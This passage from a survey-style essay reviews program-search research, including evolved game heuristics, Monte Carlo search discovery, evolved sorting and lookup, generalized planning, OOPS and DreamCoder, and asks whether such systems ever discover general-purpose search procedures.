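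A player that searched six moves deep and kept three moves at each point expanded about 162 positions per turn, while one that searched four deep and kept every move expanded about 563. The players that discarded moves were somewhat weaker overall but much faster. Benbassat and Sipper then let a six-deep player keep five moves instead of three, without any further evolution. Its score against a handwritten opponent that searched seven deep rose from 443.5 to 862, though it expanded only about 925 positions per turn and the opponent expanded more than 111,000. Evolution had found a good way of ranking moves, and the handwritten search was separate from the evolved functions, so the researchers could change how many moves it kept.

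Cazenave (2007), in *Evolving Monte-Carlo Tree Search Algorithms*, left evolution a single formula. Monte Carlo tree search judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, called playouts. It keeps a tree of the positions it has visited and needs a rule for which move to try next. The standard rule, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

μ + c × √(ln *n* / *m*)

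where μ is the move's average result so far, *n* is the number of playouts from the current position, *m* is the number that began with this move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves with few playouts, so the search keeps returning to moves it has neglected.

Cazenave evolved replacements for this rule in the game of Go. The primitives were arithmetic operations, constants and statistics that the tree search already collected, and the candidate formulas competed in tournaments. The system discarded any formula that didn't refer to the move under consideration, because it could not choose between moves. On a 7 by 7 board with 1,000 playouts per move, the best formula beat UCT in 86% of games, but UCT won when both had many more playouts.

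Cazenave then evolved formulas for use within RAVE, a refinement of UCT that relies on a quick estimate of a move's value until the move has had enough playouts of its own. One of the best formulas is short enough to read. It is mostly a sum of averages, with the largest weight on how well a move has done in other playouts when its four neighboring points looked the same. With this formula and 10,000 playouts per move, the program won 65.5% of its games against GNU Go on a 9 by 9 board, compared with 51% using ordinary RAVE and 40% using UCT.

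The heuristic and the search are clearly separate here. The evolved formula turns a few statistics into a number. The handwritten code runs the playouts, compares the numbers and picks the highest, and it would do this even with a bad formula. Evolution improved the search, but it didn't discover any part of it that compares alternatives.

### Experiments in which search was the assigned task

Some researchers have used program search specifically to find search algorithms. In *Searching for Search Algorithms*, Ross (2002) devised a small language of search operations and used genetic programming to combine them into algorithms for the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. He scored each candidate algorithm by how well it did on the problem. Evolution favored hill-climbing, which makes small changes to one route and keeps those that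 shorten it, for some sets of cities and genetic algorithms, which breed a population of routes, for others. One run also produced a new kind of crossover. Ross found that the results depended strongly on the available primitives, as well as on the size of the problem, how he represented it and how much computation he allowed.

This is meta-optimization, because the assigned task was to build a good optimizer. Hauptman and Sipper's experiment is less clear. The programs had to find mating moves, and searching was a means to that end, but the researchers chose the primitives and the fitness formula with search in mind.

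The clearest example of meta-optimization here is by Maes, Lupien St-Pierre and Ernst (2012), in *Monte Carlo Search Algorithm Discovery for One Player Games*. They built search algorithms for puzzles from five components:

- `simulate` plays random moves until the game ends.
- `repeat` runs another component a set number of times.
- `lookahead` runs another component once after each legal move.
- `step` uses another component to choose a move, makes it, and continues from there.
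- `select` keeps a tree of statistics and uses the UCT rule to favor promising moves.

The components can be nested. For example, `step(lookahead(simulate))` plays one random game after each legal move, makes the move that led to the best game, and repeats this until the puzzle ends. UCT is written with four components, as `step(repeat(select(simulate)))`.

Maes and colleagues listed every combination of up to five components, with a few settings for each, instead of evolving algorithms. Removing duplicates left 3,155 candidates. They ran these on training problems, about 100 times each on average, and gave more runs to the ones that were doing well.

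All 3,155 were search algorithms, because the surrounding code ran each one repeatedly until its budget ran out and then returned the best sequence of moves found. Even `simulate` alone therefore compares many random games. The experiment could discover which search algorithm works best on a puzzle, but it could not have returned anything other than a search algorithm.

The discovered algorithms' gains over standard ones varied by puzzle. On 16 by 16 Sudoku grids, the best discovered algorithm filled an average of 198.9 of the 256 cells, against 198.7 for UCT, a difference too small to be meaningful. UCT itself reappeared in 5 of the 50 top-ten places across five runs. On Morpion Solitaire, a pencil-and-paper game of drawing as many lines as possible, all ten of the top discovered algorithms slightly beat every standard one. The best averaged 91.24 lines, against 90.63 for the best standard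 algorithm.

The Sudoku experiment also shows why position counts such as Hauptman and Sipper's may not reflect running time. When each algorithm had a budget of 1,000 complete games, the UCT variants ranked between 4th and 13th out of 24. With a budget of about 2.8 seconds, they fell to between 16th and 19th, because maintaining a tree of statistics takes time that a count of games doesn't measure.

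### Longer problems and other goals

The final programs in all of these experiments compare candidates when they run, but the researchers supplied the comparisons. Whether the programs can handle longer problems or different goals also depends mostly on what the researchers supplied.

Hauptman and Sipper's primitives loop over all the legal moves in a position, so an evolved program works on both crowded and sparse boards. But none of the published primitives lets a program call itself, so it can look ahead only as far as its nested primitives reach. The exhaustive procedure can look for a mate in 10 if someone changes N, while an evolved program would need many more layers. Brave's tree-search programs could search to any depth because he had given them the self-call. The mate solvers are therefore only partly general procedures, and in 2007 Hauptman and Sipper said their most immediate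 priority was larger values of N.

The work of Maes and colleagues has the same limit. Nested Monte Carlo search, one of the standard algorithms in their comparison, is naturally defined recursively, with each level using the level below it to choose moves. Their grammar has no recursion, so each level has to be written out in full. The candidates included level 2, which takes five components, but not level 3, which takes seven.

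The order is reversed when these systems are compared on goals. The mate solvers search only for checkmate, and the Go and Reversi players only play their own games. The algorithms of Maes and colleagues take the starting position, the rules and the scoring function as inputs, so the same algorithm can work on any puzzle of this kind. Algorithms chosen on one version of Morpion Solitaire also beat the standard algorithms on another version, where good solutions look quite different. This ability to switch puzzles is close to the retargeting Wentworth has in mind when he talks about general-purpose search. But all 3,155 candidates had it, because the researchers had built it into the definition of a search component.

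Giving program search simpler parts lets it discover more, but also gives it more combinations to search. Martin and Tauritz (2015) describe this trade-off in *Hyper-Heuristics*. If the primitives are complete algorithms, program search only picks one from a list, while basic operations that can build any program produce far too many combinations to search. Martin and Tauritz chose primitives between these extremes, using parts of known algorithms. They wrote the outer loop and let genetic programming evolve what happens in each round. One of the parts they supplied is itself a small search that tries every one-bit change to a candidate solution and keeps the best result. Adding more primitives led to better algorithms but made evolution take longer. They define the right level of primitives as the highest one that can still express the best algorithm, and consider how to find it an open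 problem.

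## Looping procedures for sorting, lookup and planning

The mate solvers could look only a fixed number of moves ahead. But a program that sorts a list or looks something up in it must work on lists of any length, so it needs a loop or recursion. Several researchers have used program search to find such procedures, and the results are often short enough to read.

### Looking up a number

After Sipper's work on chess, he and Wolfson turned to a textbook exercise in *Evolving Efficient List Search Algorithms*, evolving programs that find the position of a given number, the key, in an array of numbers. They wrote the loop themselves and evolved only the code inside it. They fixed the loop to run *n* times for an unsorted array of *n* numbers, enough to look at every number. For a sorted array it runs only log₂ *n* times, rounded up, which is 13 times for 5,000 numbers. Because the loop always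 stops, the evolved programs also avoid the endless calls that make recursive programs so fragile.

The evolved code could read the key, the current round number and the value at the current position (`INDEX`). It could compare values, branch, and change `INDEX` and two other variables, `M0` and `M1`, which started at the first and last positions. Wolfson and Sipper also supplied the midpoint, (`M0` + `M1`) / 2, as a primitive. The program's answer was the value of `INDEX` after the last round.

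The unsorted case was easy. Evolution solved it in 46 of 50 runs, and in three of them the random starting population of 250 programs already contained a perfect one. One solution, leaving out an instruction that has no effect, is:

```
if the value at INDEX is the key, leave INDEX alone
otherwise, set INDEX to the number of the current round
```

This steps through the array until it reaches the key, then stays there.

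The sorted case took longer, with 35 perfect solutions in 50 runs. Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues, in *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, add that the successful runs lasted between 29 minutes and 6 days. Evolution used arrays of at most 100 numbers, but the 35 programs made no errors on arrays of up to 5,000. Wolfson and Sipper simplified one of them by hand, from 50 nodes to 14:

```
set INDEX to the midpoint of M0 and M1
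if the key is greater than the value at INDEX:
    set M0 to the midpoint, and INDEX to M1
otherwise:
    set M1 to the midpoint
```

This is binary search, which halves the range that could contain the key in every round. For example, suppose the array is 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 45, 52, 70, in positions 0 to 7, and the key is 45:

| Round | `M0` and `M1` | Midpoint | Value there | What the program does |
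|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 7 | 3 | 20 | The key is greater, so `M0` becomes 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 5 | 45 | The key is not greater, so `M1` becomes 5 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 31 | The key is greater, so `M0` becomes 4 and `INDEX` becomes 5 |

The program reaches the key in round 2 but doesn't test for equality, so it continues. The odd-looking instruction that sets `INDEX` to `M1` gives the right answer at the end.

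Wolfson and Sipper worried that the midpoint primitive supplied too much of the solution, so they removed it and let evolution build a small function from `M0`, `M1`, the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and ordinary arithmetic. With longer training arrays, 12 of 50 runs succeeded, and the functions evolved in those runs all computed the midpoint or something very close to it.

That is a real discovery, but the rest of the setup still favoured binary search. Because the number of rounds was limited, a program that stepped through the array one position at a time could not get a perfect score. The two variables already marked the ends of the range. The score measured how far the returned position was from the right one, so partial solutions earned some credit. For example, a program that always returns the middle position is off by about a quarter of the array's length on average, against about half for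 one that always returns the first position.

### Sorting

Sorting usually takes nested loops or recursion. In *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014) evolved short Python programs from comparisons, assignments and loops that could be nested. They scored each program by the share of pairs of numbers it left in the right order. No run produced a sorting program, even with a population of 10,000 programs instead of 500.

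They then added one primitive, which swaps two items in the output list. All 100 runs with nested loops now succeeded, while runs with loops that could only follow one another still failed. One program, from generation 10, is:

```
for every position i:
    for every position j:
        if the item at j is greater than the item at i, swap them
```

Given 3, 1, 2, it makes no swaps when i is the first position. When i is the second position, it swaps the 3 and the 1, giving 1, 3, 2. When i is the third, it swaps the 3 and the 2, giving 1, 2, 3.

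O'Neill and colleagues conclude that genetic programming has trouble evolving a sort from low-level primitives. According to Wolfson and Sipper, Kinnear had already found in 1993 that sorting became harder to evolve as the primitives became less specific to the problem. But without a swap operation, the assignments in O'Neill and colleagues' grammar could only copy numbers from the input list into the output list, so a program had no direct way to rearrange what it had already written. The failures may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of expressing a sort in that grammar as to the limits of evolutionary search.

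The evolved sort takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, like most others in this literature. *Evolving Efficient Recursive Sorting Algorithms* (Agapitos and Lucas, 2006) reports a faster one, whose number of method calls grows roughly as *n* log *n*. For a list of 1,000 items, *n*² is a million and *n* log₂ *n* is about 10,000. Agapitos and Lucas supplied recursion and a simple package of list operations, and tried five measures of how disordered a list was.

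Much of the speed probably came from the supplied *filter* operation, which picks out the items that meet a condition. Quicksort, a standard fast sorting method, needs little else. It takes one item, filters the rest into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. Wolfson and Sipper note that when Agapitos and Lucas replaced the handmade filter with a subroutine that evolution had to write, they got a slower algorithm, whose running time grew as *n*².

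### One program for a family of planning problems

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, and its solution is a list of actions. Generalized planning looks for one program that solves a whole family of these problems. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to open a lock at the left end of a corridor with a key at the right end. The program "move right to the end, pick up the key, move left to the end, open the lock" works for every corridor and starting position, while a list of actions works for one corridor and one starting position.

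*Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2021) introduced Best-First Generalized Planning (BFGP), an algorithm that finds such programs. The user sets the number of lines and the number of pointers, which are variables that hold positions. The last line ends the program, and every other line contains an action from the planning problem, an operation on pointers, or a conditional jump to another line. Comparing two pointers subtracts one from the other and sets two flags, which record whether the result is zero and whether it is positive. The jumps depend on these flags.

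BFGP's program for reversing a list has seven lines. Pointer i starts at position 0:

```
0  set j to the last position
1  swap the items at i and j
2  move j back by one
3  move i forward by one
4  compare j with i
5  if j is not less than i, jump to line 1
6  end
```

On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 it makes three passes:

| Pass | Positions swapped | List afterwards | i and j afterwards | Next step |
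|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 5 | 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 1 and 4 | Jump to line 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 6, 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2 and 3 | Jump to line 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 and 2 | End |

If the list has an odd number of items, the last pass swaps the middle item with itself, which changes nothing. *Computing Programs for Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2022) gives a shorter version in which j starts at the last position, so the swap is on line 0. The jump still goes to line 1, which would skip the swap on later passes, so only the first and last items would be exchanged. This must be a misprint for line 0.

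BFGP starts from an empty program and writes one line at a time. It runs each partial program on all the training problems until it reaches a blank line, then tries every allowed instruction there. It discards programs that end with a wrong answer or loop forever, and uses best-first search to extend the most promising of the rest. In the configuration that worked best, it ranks programs by the squared difference between the current values and the goal, smallest first, and breaks ties in favor of programs with fewer jumps.

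For the six-item list, the squared difference is 70 at the start and 20 after the first swap, so a program with only lines 0 and 1 already scores better than an empty one. The next three lines don't change the list, so the score doesn't help in choosing them. BFGP has to try many combinations of lines until it adds the jump, which completes the reversal and brings the difference to zero.

These are results for four of the eight tasks, all with the same configuration:

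| Task | Lines | Pointers | Seconds | Programs evaluated | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 7 | 3 | 1.4 | 7,700 | 50,000 items |
| Carry balls to another room | 8 | 4 | 6.9 | 37,300 | 1,011 balls |
| Find the smallest item | 7 | 3 | 80 | 300,000 | 50,000 items |
| Sort a list | 9 | 3 | 713 | 4.5 million | 31 items |

The training lists had 2 to 21 items, and the tests on reversal and on finding the smallest item used much longer lists. The sorting test was weaker because half of its 20 lists were no longer than the longest training list. In a longer journal version, *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2023) trained on lists of 2 to 11 items and tested a different sorting program on lists of 12 to 111 items, and the program passed every test.

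In the journal version, BFGP's results on list reversal also depended heavily on where one pointer started. When it started at the end of the list, BFGP found a six-line program in under a second, after evaluating 2,560 programs. When both pointers started at the beginning and nothing marked the end, the search took 676 seconds and evaluated 2.5 million programs. It also produced a slower method, which brings the last item to the front by shifting all the others along, then repeats this for the rest of the list. Testing this method on 102 lists of up to 11,100 items took almost an hour, whereas the two-pointer method took 2.7 seconds on 50 lists of up to 50,000 items.

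BFGP struggles mainly with longer programs. In the sorting task, it can choose from roughly 50 instructions for each of eight lines, which allows tens of trillions of programs. Scoring programs and rejecting failures early let it find a solution after 4.5 million, but every extra line multiplies the number of possible programs. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues wrote programs by hand for seven harder domains to show that their language could express the solutions, but BFGP couldn't find these within its time and memory limits. The longest, for scheduling satellite photographs, has 43 lines.

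The corridor is also difficult because the goal is only that the lock be open, so a program that fetches the key counts as no closer to the goal than an empty program. In the work on landmarks, Segovia-Aguas and colleagues have the system identify conditions that every solution must meet along the way, such as holding the key, and give programs credit for meeting them. The assisted recursive calls of Moraglio and colleagues address the same reachability problem, but with landmarks the system derives the intermediate steps from the problem description.

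### A recursive traversal generated by a planner

The same group also used an ordinary planner to search for programs. In *Hierarchical Finite State Controllers for Generalized Planning*, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2019) searched for controllers, which are small machines with a few internal states. In each state, the controller checks a condition, takes an action and moves to another state. A hierarchical controller can also call another controller or itself.

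The planner generates a controller using two kinds of action. The first kind writes a piece of the controller, such as the action to take in state 2 if a given condition holds. The second kind runs the existing pieces on the training problem. A plan reaches the goal only if it writes a complete controller and that controller solves the problem.

One task was to visit every node of a binary tree. From a single training tree, the planner took 141 seconds to produce a plan of 102 steps, which wrote a controller equivalent to this:

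```
traverse(n):
    while n is a node:
        visit n
        set child to the left child of n
        traverse(child)
        set n to the right child of n
    visit child
```

This is a recursive depth-first traversal. It goes down the right-hand side of the tree and calls itself on each node's left subtree. The last line has no effect. The planner put it there because the controller format requires an action for every transition. The planner also had its own way of checking whether n was a node, which was to test whether n equaled itself. That test is false when n has no value.

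Segovia-Aguas and colleagues supplied a mechanism for self-calls, the operations for moving to a left or right child, and a limit on the number of states. Brave provided about as much help for evolutionary search in his tree-search experiment. The planner had to put the operations and self-calls in order, which it did without a population or random changes.

The planner failed to find a solution within an hour for the task of visiting every square of a grid. The researchers then split the task into parts. The planner generated one controller that moves along a row, another that returns to the first column, and then a third that calls both. Generating all three took 4 seconds in total.

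### Which of these programs search

Every program here is a general procedure. On the other questions the programs differ:

| Program | Main parts supplied | Compares candidates when it runs | Accepts other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step lookup | Loop over the array | Yes, tests positions against the key | Any key |
| Binary search | Short loop, markers for both ends, usually the midpoint | Only a few positions | Any key |
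| Evolved sort | Nested loops, swap | No, compares items but not orderings | No |
| List reversal | Pointers, swap, conditional jumps | No | No |
| Smallest item | Pointers, comparisons, conditional jumps | Yes, keeps the smallest so far | No |
| Tree traversal | Self-calls, moves to child nodes | No | No |

The step-by-step lookup searches in the same limited way as Brave's tree-search programs, by testing one item after another. Binary search is much faster because it rules out most positions without looking at them, which also makes it less search-like by Vendrov's measure.

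The generated controller traverses a tree depth-first, as many planners do, but it does not plan. The nodes in a planner's tree are situations that could arise, and the planner scores them to decide what to do. The controller visits real nodes without scoring them or choosing where to go. To choose a plan, it would need a tree of predicted outcomes, a criterion for scoring them, and a record of the best node so far.

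The program for finding the smallest item has two of those parts. It goes through the list, compares each item with the smallest so far and keeps the smaller one. If each item were a plan's predicted score, with lower scores being better, this loop would choose the best plan. But the problem supplies the items, so the program does not have to generate alternatives or predict their results. Doing so would be hard in BFGP's language, because actions change the problem's actual state and no instruction copies that state for trial actions. A program could test an action only by taking it and then undoing it.

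None of the tasks required a program that searches. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues point out that many planning domains have polynomial-time solutions, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The program for carrying balls picks one up, takes it to the other room, drops it, comes back and repeats. It uses only one of the robot's two arms, so it makes about twice as many trips as necessary, but it always succeeds. A planner could compare different orders for moving the balls and save some trips by using both arms. But the score didn't require fewer trips, and a planner would be longer and harder to find.

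Another BFGP program moves an agent to any place in a corridor. The agent goes right until it has passed the destination, then left until it arrives. Changing the destination doesn't require changing the program, which is a small version of Wentworth's retargeting, but the program never compares two routes.

Later work confirms how simple these solutions are. *Novelty and Lifted Helpful Actions in Generalized Planning* (Lei, Lipovetzky and Ehinger, 2023) sped up the program search by discarding programs that repeat the same action too often. In ten of the fourteen domains, the search still found a solution when no action except jumps could be repeated. The other four needed some action twice, for example to go in two directions.

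*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) contrasts stacking blocks with Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. Deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time for stacking blocks but is PSPACE-complete for Sokoban. A polynomial-time method for Sokoban would therefore also solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no such method. This makes a short, fast loop that solves every level very unlikely, though it doesn't prove that a Sokoban program must search. Trying moves out in the real puzzle would not work either, because the agent can't pull a box back out of a corner. The 2021 and 2023 papers on BFGP don't include Sokoban, even among the tasks with handwritten solutions.

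*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) notes that researchers usually learn a heuristic to speed up search in domains such as Sokoban, where a compact policy that works almost everywhere is hard or impossible to learn. The heuristic typically guides a standard algorithm such as A*, so the arrangement is the same as in the evolved Reversi players.

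## Reusable procedures: the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver and DreamCoder

BFGP and the evolutionary systems described so far start every task with only the primitives that researchers gave them. If program search could reuse code from earlier tasks, it might build its own high-level primitives, and researchers would have less reason to supply them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) describes OOPS, a system that keeps whole programs and reuses them on later tasks. DreamCoder (2021) keeps the parts that its programs have in common.

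### Levin's universal search

OOPS extends Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. A search that runs programs one at a time, from shortest to longest, can get stuck if programs can loop, because a short program may run forever and no general test can detect this in advance. Levin search therefore limits how long each program runs. It sets a total limit of T steps and runs each program for at most T times its prior probability, which is usually lower for longer programs. If no program solves the task, it doubles T and starts again.

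For example, suppose a language has ten equally likely instructions, so a two-instruction program has probability 1/100 and a four-instruction program has probability 1/10,000. Suppose also that one program of each length solves the task. The shorter one tries possible answers one after another and needs 1,000 steps, while the longer one computes the answer directly in 50.

| T | Steps allowed for the two-instruction program | Steps allowed for the four-instruction program |
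|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 655 | 6 |
| 131,072 | 1,310 | 13 |
| 524,288 | 5,242 | 52 |

The two-instruction program finishes first, at T = 131,072. If it had needed 10,000 steps, the four-instruction program would have finished first. A preference for short programs can therefore favor one that searches, as long as its search isn't too slow.

The probabilities of all complete programs add up to at most 1, so each round takes at most T steps, and all the rounds up to T = 131,072 together take at most 262,143. In general, Levin search is slower than the best program for the task by a constant factor, which doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But this constant is roughly 1 divided by that program's probability, and every extra instruction in this example multiplies it by ten. Schmidhuber says that with such constants the method may be an academic exercise.

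Levin search succeeds if the complete program is short and fast enough. Like simpler kinds of enumeration, it doesn't depend on partly correct programs.

### How OOPS reuses its programs

OOPS works through a series of tasks, usually from easy to hard. When it finds a program that solves a task, it freezes that program. Later programs can call the frozen program or edit a copy of it, but they can't change the original.

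OOPS then splits the search time for the next task in half. One half goes to programs that begin with the latest successful program and add instructions to the end. OOPS has to test these only on the new task, because on the earlier tasks they stop before they reach the added instructions. The other half goes to fresh programs, which must solve the new task and all the earlier ones.

OOPS also runs each candidate program while writing it. It adds an instruction only when the program has executed everything written so far and needs another to continue. By then the program may have changed the probabilities of the possible next instructions, so its first few instructions can change how OOPS searches for the rest of the program.

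Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal searcher with the same probabilities and the same stored programs. Dividing the time into halves, doubling T, and undoing the effects of failed candidates each account for a factor of two. This guarantee is of little use if the probabilities make the solution extremely unlikely, because the ideal searcher will then take extremely long too.

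### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for 3 disks and more than a billion for 30. A short recursive procedure generates all of these solutions:

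```
hanoi(source, spare, destination, n):
    if n is 0, return
    hanoi(source, destination, spare, n − 1)
    move the top disk from source to destination
    hanoi(spare, source, destination, n − 1)
```

Schmidhuber supplied 73 instructions. Most were for arithmetic, loops, function calls and editing memory, and the final solutions used very few of them. Three of the puzzle-specific instructions move a disk or swap the roles of two pegs. Three of the general ones make up a template for recursion:

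- `defnp` begins a procedure that returns if *n* is 0 and otherwise lowers *n* by 1.
- `calltp` adds a call to the procedure itself.
- `endnp` finishes the procedure and runs it.

This helps the system a lot. `defnp` already includes the base case, which caused so much trouble in the evolutionary experiments on recursion. Schmidhuber also gave the system the number of disks as an input and made several instructions more likely from the start, including those that select the puzzle's operations.

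Even so, OOPS could not solve Hanoi with more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore trained it first on a simpler task, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos, for *n* from 1 to 30. He then gave it 30 Hanoi tasks. Neither kind of task gave credit for partial solutions.

| Time since the start | Solved so far | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | A single 1 and 2 | Works only for this case |
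| About 1 minute | Up to 3 of each | Same program with instructions added |
| About 1 hour | Up to 5 of each | Same program with still more added |
| 0.3 days | All 30 symbol tasks | New recursive program |
| Over 1 day | 2 disks | Odd program that isn't general |
| About 3 days | 3 disks | New recursive program |
| About 4 days | 30 disks | Same recursive program |

The recursive program for the symbol task is `defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp`. It writes a 1, calls itself with *n* − 1, and then writes a 2. For *n* = 2, the outer call writes the first 1 and the last 2, and the inner call writes the 1 and 2 between them.

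OOPS found this program on the sixth task, when finding a new program for all six cases had come to take less time than extending the old one again. OOPS always spent half of its search time on new programs, so special cases couldn't crowd out recursion as they had in Whigham and McKay's experiment.

The Hanoi solver that OOPS found for three disks also worked for any other number. OOPS spent much of the last day running it, since the 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps. Over the four days, OOPS tested about 94 billion partial programs.

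### What the earlier task contributed

The full Hanoi program is `c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp`. The first three instructions change the probabilities of instructions in the search, and the last seven build the recursive procedure that moves the disks. `c3` and `dec` produce the number 2, and `boostq` uses it to raise the probability of every instruction in the second frozen program. That program was the recursive solver for ones and twos, so the recursion template became much more likely.

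The boost raised the probability of each instruction from the template from about 0.2% to about 8%, and the procedure needs four of them, counting `calltp` twice. To get the boost, OOPS had to find the three opening instructions, which had a combined probability of 0.3%. Even so, the ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the seven-instruction procedure alone.

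The ratio is about 2,000. Schmidhuber estimates that the search was sped up by "a factor of 1000 or so", from several years to a few days. He calculated this from the probabilities and did not run the search without the earlier task, which would have taken years.

He also reports that if he had supplied only the instructions that the solution uses, all equally likely, the probability of the procedure would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. OOPS could have solved ten disks in under an hour with no earlier training. That probability is about 13,000 times higher than what OOPS achieved through experience, so choosing the right instructions by hand would have helped more than learning did.

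### Whether OOPS discovered a search method

Schmidhuber calls this use of `boostq` metasearching, because the program changes the search that finds it. I think OOPS instead discovered a heuristic for its own search, because handwritten code still proposed the instructions, ran them, backtracked after failures and allocated time. The boost also used a supplied instruction, which goes through an old program and raises all the probabilities itself. OOPS found when to use that instruction and which program to apply it to.

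The result resembles Cazenave's evolved formulas for Go, which improved a handwritten tree search, but Cazenave's stated aim was to improve the search, while the task in OOPS was to move disks. The opening instructions did nothing for that task, and OOPS found them only because they made the rest of the program easier to find. This is a small case of program search finding an aid to search that nobody had asked it to find, though Schmidhuber had made `boostq` more likely in advance because he expected it to be useful. His language also lets a program define several sets of probabilities and switch between them, but none of the solutions he lists does this.

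Once the Hanoi solver starts moving disks, it doesn't search, because the recursion determines every move. It works for any number of disks, and since the pegs are inputs, it can also move the stack to a different peg, but it can't solve any other puzzle. Schmidhuber notes that planners of the time, which did compare sequences of moves, tended to fail beyond 15 disks, so a program that avoids searching has an advantage on this puzzle.

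OOPS also depends on a teacher to choose a good series of tasks. Given only a hard task, it doesn't first solve easier ones and freeze their solutions, and a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the hard task alone. Schmidhuber expects useful code to become harder to find as frozen programs accumulate. A system that kept only the generally useful parts of its programs would have less code to search.

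### How DreamCoder builds a library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that does this. Its input is a collection of related tasks, typically 100 to 200, and a set of starting primitives. It then repeats three phases:

1. **Wake.** DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks by listing programs made from the functions in its library, the most probable first. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.
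2. **Compression.** It looks for parts that the solutions have in common and adds them to the library as new functions. A new function has to shorten the solutions by more than it adds to the library.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains a neural network to look at a task's examples and predict which functions the solution will use. To get enough training data, it assembles random programs from the library and runs them to create extra tasks.

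The compression phase does more than look for repeated text. Suppose DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number:

```
double(list):
    if the list is empty, return it
    otherwise, return first item + first item,
    followed by double(rest of the list)

decrease(list):
    if the list is empty, return it
    otherwise, return first item − 1,
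    followed by decrease(rest of the list)
```

As DreamCoder first writes them, these programs share few meaningful pieces, because the arithmetic sits in the middle of the recursion. DreamCoder then uses a compact data structure to consider about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways of writing each program. In one of these versions, the arithmetic is a separate function that the recursion takes as an input. The recursion is then identical in both programs, and DreamCoder can add it to the library. This function, which programmers call *map*, applies any given operation to every item in a list.

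A larger library makes solutions shorter, but it also gives the search more functions to choose from at each point. The neural guide offsets this by giving most of them a low probability. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) report that DreamCoder initially solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems within ten minutes each, and 79.6% after training on other problems. Like the boosted probabilities in OOPS, the guide is a learned heuristic inside a handwritten search.

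### Starting from a small recursive language

In most of their experiments, Ellis and colleagues supplied *map*, *fold* or ordinary loops. To find out whether DreamCoder could invent such functions, they also gave it a much smaller language, based on the original Lisp of 1959. It had twelve primitives:

- the numbers 0 and 1, addition and subtraction
- tests for "equal" and "greater than", and an if-then-else
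- the empty list, and a test for whether a list is empty
- operations that take the first item of a list, take the rest of it, or put an item at the front

They also supplied one recursion operator, the Y combinator. It takes a function with an empty slot for a recursive call and fills the slot with the function itself. It helps less than the template in OOPS, because DreamCoder still had to find a stopping condition and a way of making the input smaller.

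The 20 tasks were typical of introductory programming courses. One was to subtract one list from another element by element, so that 1, 8, 2 and 0, 5, 1 give 1, 3, 1. DreamCoder solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues left out the neural guide because it could learn little from 20 tasks, so the gains came from the library.

The library ended up with 11 functions. The first was *fold*, which reduces a list to a single result:

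```
fold(f, start, list):
    if the list is empty, return start
    otherwise, return f(first item, fold(f, start, rest of the list))
```

This adds up a list when `f` is addition and `start` is 0. The next function was *unfold*, which does the reverse and builds a list from a starting value, for example by counting up to a limit. DreamCoder then used these two to define the other recursive functions, including *map*, *filter*, *length* and a function that pairs up two lists. Yu and Clack had supplied *foldr*, a form of *fold*, to make recursion manageable for genetic programming. DreamCoder found *fold* on its own, though its primitives already included recursion.

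DreamCoder's method of compressing programs mattered. An earlier system with a simpler method, given the same tasks, built a library of 14 functions that were more specialized. It did not find the *fold* and *unfold* basis, and it failed on the harder tasks that involve pairing up lists.

In the 2020 version, Ellis and colleagues cite the year of processor time as a reason to start with more. They argue that researchers should usually build in loops, higher-order functions and other broadly useful parts, then let the system learn the rest.

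### Recursive schemes and search

*Fold* is general, since it works on lists of any length, and very reusable, since it accepts any function that combines two values. But it isn't a search algorithm, because it visits every item in order and applies the supplied function, without itself choosing which items to visit or which result is better.

One could build a search algorithm from the functions in this library. *Unfold* could generate the numbers from 0 to 100 as possible answers, and *fold* could go through them with a function that compares two answers and returns the one that scores higher. This would be an exhaustive search over 101 candidates, and changing the scoring function would change the goal. The program would be short because the library already contains the recursion. But none of the 20 tasks required a program like this, and Ellis and colleagues report no program that generates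 possible answers and picks the best.

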